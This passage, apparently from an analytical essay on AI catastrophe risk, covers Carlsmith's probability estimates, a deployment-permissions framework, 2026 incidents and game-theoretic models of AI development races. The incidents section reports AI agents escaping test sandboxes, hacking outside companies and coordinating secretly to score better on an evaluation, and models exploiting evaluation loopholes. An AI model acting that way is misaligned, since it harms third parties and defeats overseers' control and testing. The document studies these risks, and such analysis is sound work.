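Multiplying these gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent.

Two premises in the argument involve deployment. The first is that misaligned systems will be easier to build and will look attractive to deploy, and the second is that some deployed systems will do great damage. Halving the probability of either premise lowers the overall probability of catastrophe to 2.6 percent. Certainty about the first would raise it to 12.8 percent, certainty about the second to 7.9 percent, and certainty about both to just under 20 percent. Opinions about deployment alone can therefore change the estimate by a factor of five or more.

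This arithmetic holds the other premises fixed, which is probably unrealistic. A world that deploys anything useful would probably also be slow to correct its mistakes, which would make the 40 percent for permanent loss of power too low. That figure could instead be too high if early faults were common enough to make people careful.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also make an estimate artificially low, because people are reluctant to put any one premise close to 100 percent. Carlsmith checked for this by condensing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

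The product of the premises' probabilities also leaves out some routes. A system that escapes from a test can do harm even if nobody would have wanted to deploy it, so this route doesn't require the premise about attractiveness to be true. Carlsmith mentions this case, and would add a percentage point or two for all the scenarios that don't fit his premises.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Advances in AI could account for part of such a rise. If the first two premises were certain and the rest unchanged, the product would be 9.9 percent. Companies are already racing to build planning agents, which makes both premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. That claim is broader than the original,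 since it has no 2070 deadline and isn't tied to the six premises.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Whether a misaligned system does harm depends a great deal on what people have connected it to. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, suggests starting with those connections because researchers don't agree on which abilities a system would need to escape human control, or how much of each. A company wouldn't know where to set a limit on those abilities, but it can list what it has given a system access to.

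The framework has three parts. The deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment it works in. An army that uses AI only to transcribe old documents has a very different context from one that uses it to choose targets. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the means to run code. Permissions are what the system is authorized to do with its affordances. A system that can open a social-media site may lack permission to post there, and permission to post is useless if the system can't reach the site.

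Stix and colleagues call a deployment context high-stakes if a malfunction would be severe and could spread before anyone had time to respond. They include critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself in this category. They would refuse deployment for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

One example is an assistant that manages somebody's email. Suppose its user tells it to settle a dispute with a supplier, and it decides that the quickest way is to send the supplier a confidential file. In one setup, it can see the current conversation and when the user is busy, but not why the user is busy or any of the user's files. The user must also approve every email before it is sent. The worst the assistant can do is write a bad draft, which the user deletes.

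The same model could instead be given the whole inbox, the file system and the internet, and be allowed to send and delete messages by itself. It would make the same decision, but the file would reach the supplier, and the assistant might then delete the email to tidy up. The user might not find out for weeks. If the inbox belongs to someone who protects witnesses, the leak could get a person killed.

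Stix and colleagues would remove an email assistant's internet access, which it doesn't need to answer email, and its power to delete, since it can archive messages instead. They would also limit which files it can reach, or require approval before it sends anything. Approval depends on the attention of the person giving it, and someone who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day provides little oversight. Stix and colleagues also warn that a more capable system might talk its user into granting more access.

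Stix and colleagues expect that even deployers who are careful at first will gradually give AI systems more sensitive work, more affordances and more permissions. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push deployers this way, because every restriction also makes a system less useful. An assistant that waits for approval is slower than one that doesn't, and more is lost by waiting as the assistant gets better at its job. A firm whose competitors have dropped the approval step will be tempted to drop it too, and a government that expects the winner to take everything will be tempted to put AI into military command. People may also widen access because they are wrong about how the system behaves.

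The paper calls the result a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has or could get everything it needs to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment, but it could also be an ordinary malfunction that involves no wrong goal, as when some older language models were asked about a rare string of letters and explained the word "distribute" instead. Solving misalignment would therefore not be enough. The paper concludes that every deployment would then risk a loss of control, which would very probably happen eventually.

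That conclusion is too strong if deployments can become safer over time. Suppose each deployment carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. After a thousand deployments, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent, and it approaches certainty as deployments continue. But if the chance starts at 1 percent and halves with each deployment, the chance of at least one disaster never exceeds 2 percent, however many deployments there are. Stix and colleagues don't estimate any of these probabilities, so their argument shows why safety has to keep improving but doesn't show that it won't.

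The framework is most useful where someone chooses to connect a system to something, such as an automated weapon or a power grid. The study leaves out gradual disempowerment, and a list of permissions would be a poor way to spot it because each permission might be reasonable on its own.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test, reached the internet and hacked into outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

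OpenAI found that agents had already been communicating with one another in unexpected ways since May, and had caused an outage in early July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. One of the three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 argument about takeover began with a model learning to do whatever scored well.

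Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

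So escape from testing covers at least two kinds of failure. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, while Anthropic's models had a connection that nobody meant to give them. The permissions framework would have helped with the second kind, because a careful check of what the models could reach might have found the mistake. It helps less with the first, because a list of what people have granted a system doesn't include what the system can get for itself. Stix and colleagues foresaw this about eight months before it happened, but they described it as something that highly advanced future systems might do.

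In 2021, Carlsmith listed breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorised access to resources among the warning shots that should worry people. The July incident involved both. It also supports one part of the argument that AI could take over, which is that a system can seek power without having grand ambitions. The agents were trying to solve a test, and access to other people's computers was useful for that.

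The break-in is much weaker evidence that AI systems would try to take over the world, or that they could. OpenAI describes it as a by-product of the agents' attempts at the evaluation, and a system can get a good score without controlling anything for long. The damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The incidents also don't test his fifth premise, that such failures would grow until humanity had permanently lost power.

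The test conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the incident is weak evidence about the dangers of ChatGPT but much stronger evidence about the dangers of a model before its release. Developers watch tests closely and design some of them to provoke bad behaviour, so many known failures will come from tests whatever is happening elsewhere. A run of such cases therefore would not show that most failures start in tests.

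A year without more incidents like these would be hard to interpret, because Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not their alignment improves.

The people affected can also take a long time to find out. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but an entire fast takeoff might take less time than that three-month delay.

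### Models the public has never used

Customers had no access to the model that did most of the damage in July. They also had no access to Claude Mythos in April, when Anthropic revealed that the model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios also reports that by June Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. AI therefore already does much of the work in AI research, which Stix and colleagues count as a high-stakes context.

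Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how far their best internal models are ahead of their public ones, because outsiders know only what the companies disclose. Hidden progress of this kind undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Disclosures can also be incomplete. OpenAI's agents reached a second company, Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named Modal in its public account (The News International, *OpenAI AI agent escape extended to Modal Labs, report reveals*, 2026). Modal's chief technology officer later confirmed that the agents had compromised an account there (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, 29 July 2026).

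This gap weakens any oversight that begins when a product goes on sale. By then the system may have spent months writing its developer's code, with fewer safeguards than customers would get. An outside tester who examines the public version with its guardrails isn't testing the version staff used. Tests before release are also becoming less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until after deployment.

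Staff can see more, but many own shares in their company, so deciding in favour of safety could cost them a lot of money. Carlsmith, discussing his own move to Anthropic in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, agreed that this conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He planned to accept them for the time being, partly to donate some of the money.

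Outsiders eventually got a close look at the July incident. METR published its investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and five weeks after the public first heard of the break-in. Such an investigation can establish afterwards what went wrong in a hack that lasted days, but to interrupt a sudden takeover, outsiders would need to know about a model when staff start using it and be able to watch what it does from then on.

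## Why would developers cut safety, and do more competitors make it worse?

A developer that fears a catastrophe can still cut its safety work if it believes that being careful would let a less careful rival finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation mathematically, and later papers have extended and partly corrected the model.

### A race in which safety costs speed

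In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

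A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose all developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which it still wins, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

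With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and would prefer that to losing with a payoff of 0.3. Both teams would do better if both chose complete safety. The leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the runner-up, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. But the runner-up would then have an even stronger reason to cut safety, and it can't credibly promise not to unless it has some way to bind itself.

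Averaging over all the capabilities that n teams might have gives the overall probability of disaster. When µ is no greater than e, the probability is

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)).

When µ is greater than e, the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ), which corrects for leaders so far ahead that they can be completely safe. With µ = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
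|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's safety depends on the gap between the top two teams, which tends to shrink as more join. In this example, going from two teams to five does about as much harm as doubling the enmity e. A higher maximum capability µ makes the race safer, because talent and resources then decide it and cutting corners adds little. Doubling µ does exactly as much good as halving e. Armstrong and colleagues thought the technology mostly determines µ, so people could do little about it except favour lines of research in which recklessness brings no advantage.

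### What rivals know about one another

Those figures assume that every team knows how good its rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. For two teams, the probabilities of disaster are:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
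| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest of these conditions. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will take risks too if they are close in capability. Information about rivals can therefore raise the risk, as in the first row, but it can also reduce the risk when enmity and µ are both low.

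In 2013, complete ignorance seemed a fair description of AI research, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers know much more about their own position. They can test one another's public models but not their internal ones, so they are somewhere between the second and third columns.

Adding teams can also lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56 to 72 percent. At µ = 5, the same change lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to cut safety.

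All of this assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so a small lead makes winning only somewhat more likely. They call a race decisive if small leads matter a lot, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In one case that they plot, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two at the point where a team leading by a tenth of the score it would give up for complete safety would win about 65 percent of the time. Below that point, public knowledge is safer because the leader can see that a little more recklessness would add little to its chance of winning. The leader quickly becomes more careful, and the runner-up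 responds in kind.

The paper illustrates the model with Cold War history. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. When the Soviet Union publicly showed a small lead by launching Sputnik, the United States raced to catch up and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly and set off no race. These cases show that beliefs about a rival can change how fast a state moves. They are weak evidence about disaster, because a failed satellite launch did not endanger humanity, and because the model's two kinds of information and two sizes of gap make only four cases, each needing only one well-chosen example.

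Another result from Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that *Racing to the Precipice* is too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each team gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it chooses to be less careful. AI seems closer to this case, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, before any company had won the race.

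### Making it less bad to lose

Lower enmity always makes the race safer in the original model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a financial method, the windfall clause, in which AI firms promise to give a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. Its original purpose was to spread the wealth, but it also reduces what a firm loses when a rival wins.

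If firms pledge a share τ of the windfall, and regard giving all of it away as d times as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). In the earlier example, the lead was 0.2, the enmity was 0.5 and the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. If d is 0.25, pledging half the windfall cuts the effective enmity to 0.29 and raises the leader's safety to 0.7. Pledging two thirds makes complete safety worthwhile, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.83 even though it gives most of the windfall away.

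So firms can have selfish reasons to sign the clause, and Bova and colleagues found that these reasons usually get stronger as the race becomes more dangerous. Firms also rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no firm could stay out while the others were bound. But the clause assumes that the winner can divide up the prize. A company with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to ignore the courts, and a government racing for military power may not be after money.

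### Splitting an industry between more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors through a different mechanism. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks.) In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more firms share them, each firm devotes a larger fraction to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with less safety work behind it.

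The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of pursuing AGI turns negative for each firm, counting the risk of catastrophe, but the firms race anyway. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain how an executive could sincerely call for regulation while spending billions on the technology. It doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere, since one who only wanted to hold back rivals might say the same thing.

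In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. In a concentrated industry, extra resources can let firms pursue both speed and safety, so restricting computing power could increase risk. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous. The researchers therefore see some merit in consolidation and in a cautious public developer. Consolidation would also make a seizure of power easier, which their model does not consider.

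Competitors can sometimes do better as a group by cutting safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whatever strategy has been working well. In one case, skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the big prize is close. If the chance of a serious setback from skipping safety is above about 78 percent, the developers stay safe without any regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent they skip it, though they would all do better if nobody did. Below 33 percent, they do better as a group by skipping it. The result holds with more than two competitors, and also when they share the setbacks. But developers lose only what they have earned in a setback, and the model counts nobody else's losses. If a setback could kill everyone else too, a 30 percent chance of one would not justify skipping safety.

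### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to separate two forces that make laboratories hurry: competition for the prize and the harm that falls on others. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

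Each laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and the rest to customers. Research speeds up as the models improve, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half, which accounts for three quarters of the danger, takes only 3.

Every month that a capable model is in use carries risk, and so does training a stronger one, because nobody yet knows what it will be like. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Slowing down lets more knowledge accumulate before the most dangerous stage, but it also keeps each model in use for longer. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add risk.

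Each laboratory slows down until another month of delay would no longer reduce the danger enough to be worth it. How much is enough depends on who is deciding. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everybody, delay costs the industry only the discount on later profits, r, which is 0.25 percent a month. A laboratory in a race requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, and it multiplies r because each laboratory counts only one Nth of the danger it adds. The second term represents the contest, where π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. With three laboratories, π at one half and κ at 0.075, the total is 0.75 plus 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the requirement under the common rule. This result doesn't require a winner-takes-all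 market, since a laboratory a full year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win only 55 percent of the time.

Gan then removes the two forces separately and together:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
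| No reward for speed, but each counts only a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. If laboratories first start counting all the danger they add, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 percent. The order matters because the effects of the contest and of ignoring danger multiply. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for the prize, so removing either effect also weakens the other.

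The common rule that performs so well nearly halts capability research, giving it less than a thousandth of computing power, and adds more than four years. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the best version would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

More laboratories make this race worse too. With two, the laboratories would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53 percent. With four, they would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81 percent. These figures apply when adding a laboratory doesn't by itself add danger. If it does, the existing laboratories may slow down in response, but the total risk still rises in every case as the number of laboratories goes from one to five.

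### One careful laboratory, or complete openness

If only one of the three laboratories slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. University of Chicago researchers are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down as well, provided they believe the commitment. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint can go either way. With N laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of staying in business, and speed up if it is less. For three laboratories that threshold is 3, and the prize is assumed to be exactly 3 times the value of staying in business, so rivals respond only if one laboratory slows down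 drastically.

Complete openness does much better. If every laboratory published each capability finding immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each laboratory's research would also change the danger and the arrival date for everyone in equal proportion, so each laboratory would weigh those effects as the whole industry would. In the model, the laboratories then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

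This is consistent with the earlier result that information makes races more dangerous, because that result concerned knowing how close rivals are, not sharing their discoveries. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, because the rival might still overtake it. If the two share all their discoveries, neither can overtake the other. Partial openness could therefore be worse than either full openness or secrecy, if it brought competitors closer together but still let one pull ahead by being reckless. Real publication would probably be partial, because companies would delay some findings and withhold others. Foreign rivals would read whatever was published. Publishing everything would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the research.

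### The assumed numbers

Most of the important numbers are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent, the three companies and the judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40 percent all come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. Gan needs a powerful contest to explain why companies would go so fast despite a 75 percent chance of ruin.

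Another explanation is that developers don't believe the full-speed risk is 75 percent. At 25 percent, removing the contest first accounts for 69 percent of the reduction and removing it second for 20 percent, an average of 44. Below about 12 percent, impatience and the harm that falls on others are enough to push laboratories past the assumed speed without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, but the survey questions weren't about a full-speed takeoff, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the people running AI companies think like the median researcher, the prize may explain much less of their hurry than the headline figures suggest, and persuading them of the danger might slow them down more than changing the prize would.

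The model also fails to fit a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, because each month then carries so much danger that speeding up greatly reduces exposure. A laboratory whose rivals spend half their computing power on research would do better either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as it can. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts include takeoffs this short, with medians for this stretch ranging from 9 to 18 months. If the contest keeps its original strength, the model has laboratories racing at maximum speed when takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months.

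The model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff and assumes the danger ends when the takeoff does. The common rule maximises the laboratories' combined payoff, so it excludes both the public's losses in a catastrophe and the benefits the public would miss during a delay.

### Why audits don't slow the race

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Laboratories' reward for a head start, Nr + κ(N − 1)π, doesn't depend on safety effort, so an audit that makes them do more safety work leaves that reward unchanged. But the extra safety work makes each additional month of speed less dangerous, so laboratories go faster.

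If every laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the share used for all research would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and the increase would come entirely from computing power used to serve customers. The probability of catastrophe would still fall, from 75 to about 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be about 4 percent. Audits might also make safety research more productive. If the same effort produced a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63 percent if laboratories kept the same speed, but they would speed up, and the risk would be 66 percent.

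Audits can therefore save lives in this model without slowing any laboratory down. This result assumes that audits only lead to more or better safety work. If an auditor could also stop a laboratory from training its next AI system, the audit would limit the laboratory's speed, and the result would no longer apply.

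## Can a danger shared by all competitors hold them back?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why rivals who would all prefer to slow down find it so hard.

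Three recent models differ on how far a shared hazard restrains competitors. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that two countries can sustain mutual restraint once the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds what either would gain by speeding up. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race, so rivals race even when they expect it to leave them worse off. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the hazard is low and can pace themselves if it is high, while in between, either outcome is possible.

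### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

A small example, with illustrative numbers that don't come from any of the papers, shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing safely is worth 0, ruin is worth -100 to everyone, and a newly deployed system has a 10 percent chance of causing ruin. A developer must choose between deploying now and waiting.

| What happens if the developer waits | Value of deploying | Value of waiting | Deploying is |
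|---|---|---|---|
| A rival deploys, and the chance of ruin is still 10% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 | −0.1 × 100 = −10 | better by 9 |
| Nobody deploys, and the chance of ruin is zero | −1 | 0 | worse by 1 |

If the loss from ruin is 1,000 instead of 100, deploying is still better than waiting by 9 when a rival would deploy anyway, because the expected payoff of both options falls by another 90. If waiting would remove the danger, deploying is worse than waiting by 91. So a shared danger holds developers back only if their own restraint reduces it.

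Tan's model has the same structure as the top row. Two rivals are competing for a prize V. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, each rival loses D. When the loser gets none of the prize, deploying first is better than coming second if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D.

The ruin term is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves V > I/π. Deployment is worth more than nothing only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because rivals there rush to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. If I is 1 and the other numbers are as before, rivals rush once the prize is worth more than 1.1, but they expect to gain only if it is worth more than 12.2. A worse disaster makes the suicide region larger. For example, doubling the loss from ruin raises the second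 threshold to 23.3 but leaves the first at 1.1. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also describe firms in a crowded industry racing at an expected loss, though for a different reason.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a first strike avoids war if its enemy also holds back, so the damage from war counts only against striking. The bottom row of the table shows this case, in which a more destructive war does make states more cautious.

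The shared danger cancels out exactly only if the rival deploys immediately and its system is just as dangerous. Tan's model assumes that a system becomes safer the longer its developer spends on safety research, but it compares leading with following at a single moment, when the safety level is the same either way. Suppose that waiting delays the rival long enough to cut the chance of ruin from 10 to 5 percent. If ruin means a loss of 100, deploying is still better, but its advantage falls from 9 to 4. If the loss is more than 180, waiting is better. So when waiting reduces the risk even modestly, a large enough disaster is a reason to wait.

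The prospect of a worse disaster can also give developers more reason to hurry. A developer who thinks its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing ruin and its rival's has a 15 percent chance gains 14 by deploying first. If ruin is twice as bad, it gains 19. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. If two rivals each believe their own system is the safer one, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

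### Restraint that lasts only if it comes first

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of winning. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm c from misuse, loss of control or war.

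If its rival is being careful, a country can raise its chance of winning from one half to 1 − x by accelerating. The expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which it has to weigh against c. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the gain is 3. If c is 2, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 4, neither country wants to accelerate first. Because accelerating only improves a country's odds, c can deter it without exceeding the full difference between winning and losing, A − B. It never has to exceed half that difference.

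A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses a similar threshold as a probability. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country whose rival has paused should pause too once the chance of ruin is above 10 percent. If ruin is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. How bad losing would be doesn't affect the threshold, because a country can't lose to a rival that has paused.

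But high costs don't rule out a race in the RAND model. If one country is already accelerating, both bear c whether or not the other joins in, and joining in still gains the other country 3. The cost cancels just as it does in Tan's model. Tan explains the disagreement in much the same way, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to begin a race, whereas the cancellation applies to a race already under way. Each country wants to do what the other is doing, so two countries can remain stuck in a race even if both would prefer restraint.

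This depends on the assumption that one country's haste creates all the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two hasty countries were more dangerous than one. Suppose one hasty country does 4 units of harm to everyone and two do 8. Joining a race would then bring a country 4 more units of harm for a gain of 3, so it would do better to hold back even if its rival didn't.

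Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a version of this into their model of two states. Whoever wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the fairly low technical uncertainty of the paper's main example, and measure the cost of catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. Working through the paper's formulas gives three ranges:

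- Below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does whatever it expects the other to do.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

In the top range, a state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and pausing cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, that reduction outweighs the better odds of winning from racing. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. "Pausing" in this model is closer to slow and careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's title, because somebody still builds superintelligence when both states pause.

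Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. A country that abandons restraint gains for one round, after which its rival accelerates permanently. If AGI is probably many rounds away, this threat can be enough to sustain restraint, provided that the countries earn more from ordinary AI when both are careful than when both rush. If AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, the rival may never get the chance to retaliate. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), however, begins with a single round in which rivals sabotage each other, and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. It finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding existential risks that accumulate over time.

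### How high the hazard has to be

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. While the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits, and the further ahead they are, the likelier it is. If the firms keep level with safety, there is no risk. Five quantities decide the result:

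- α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow from its own progress at full speed.
- β is the rate at which they shrink because of its rival's progress at full speed.
- g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' full speed.
- r is the rate at which firms discount later profits.
- The effective hazard, h, converts the changing danger of a race into one constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same amount.

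If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. Racing is therefore worth 1/(r + h − (α − β)) times a firm's current rate of profit. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but without any danger, and pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, so this cutoff is 0.5. Racing stops being stable only at a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 1 here.

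| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
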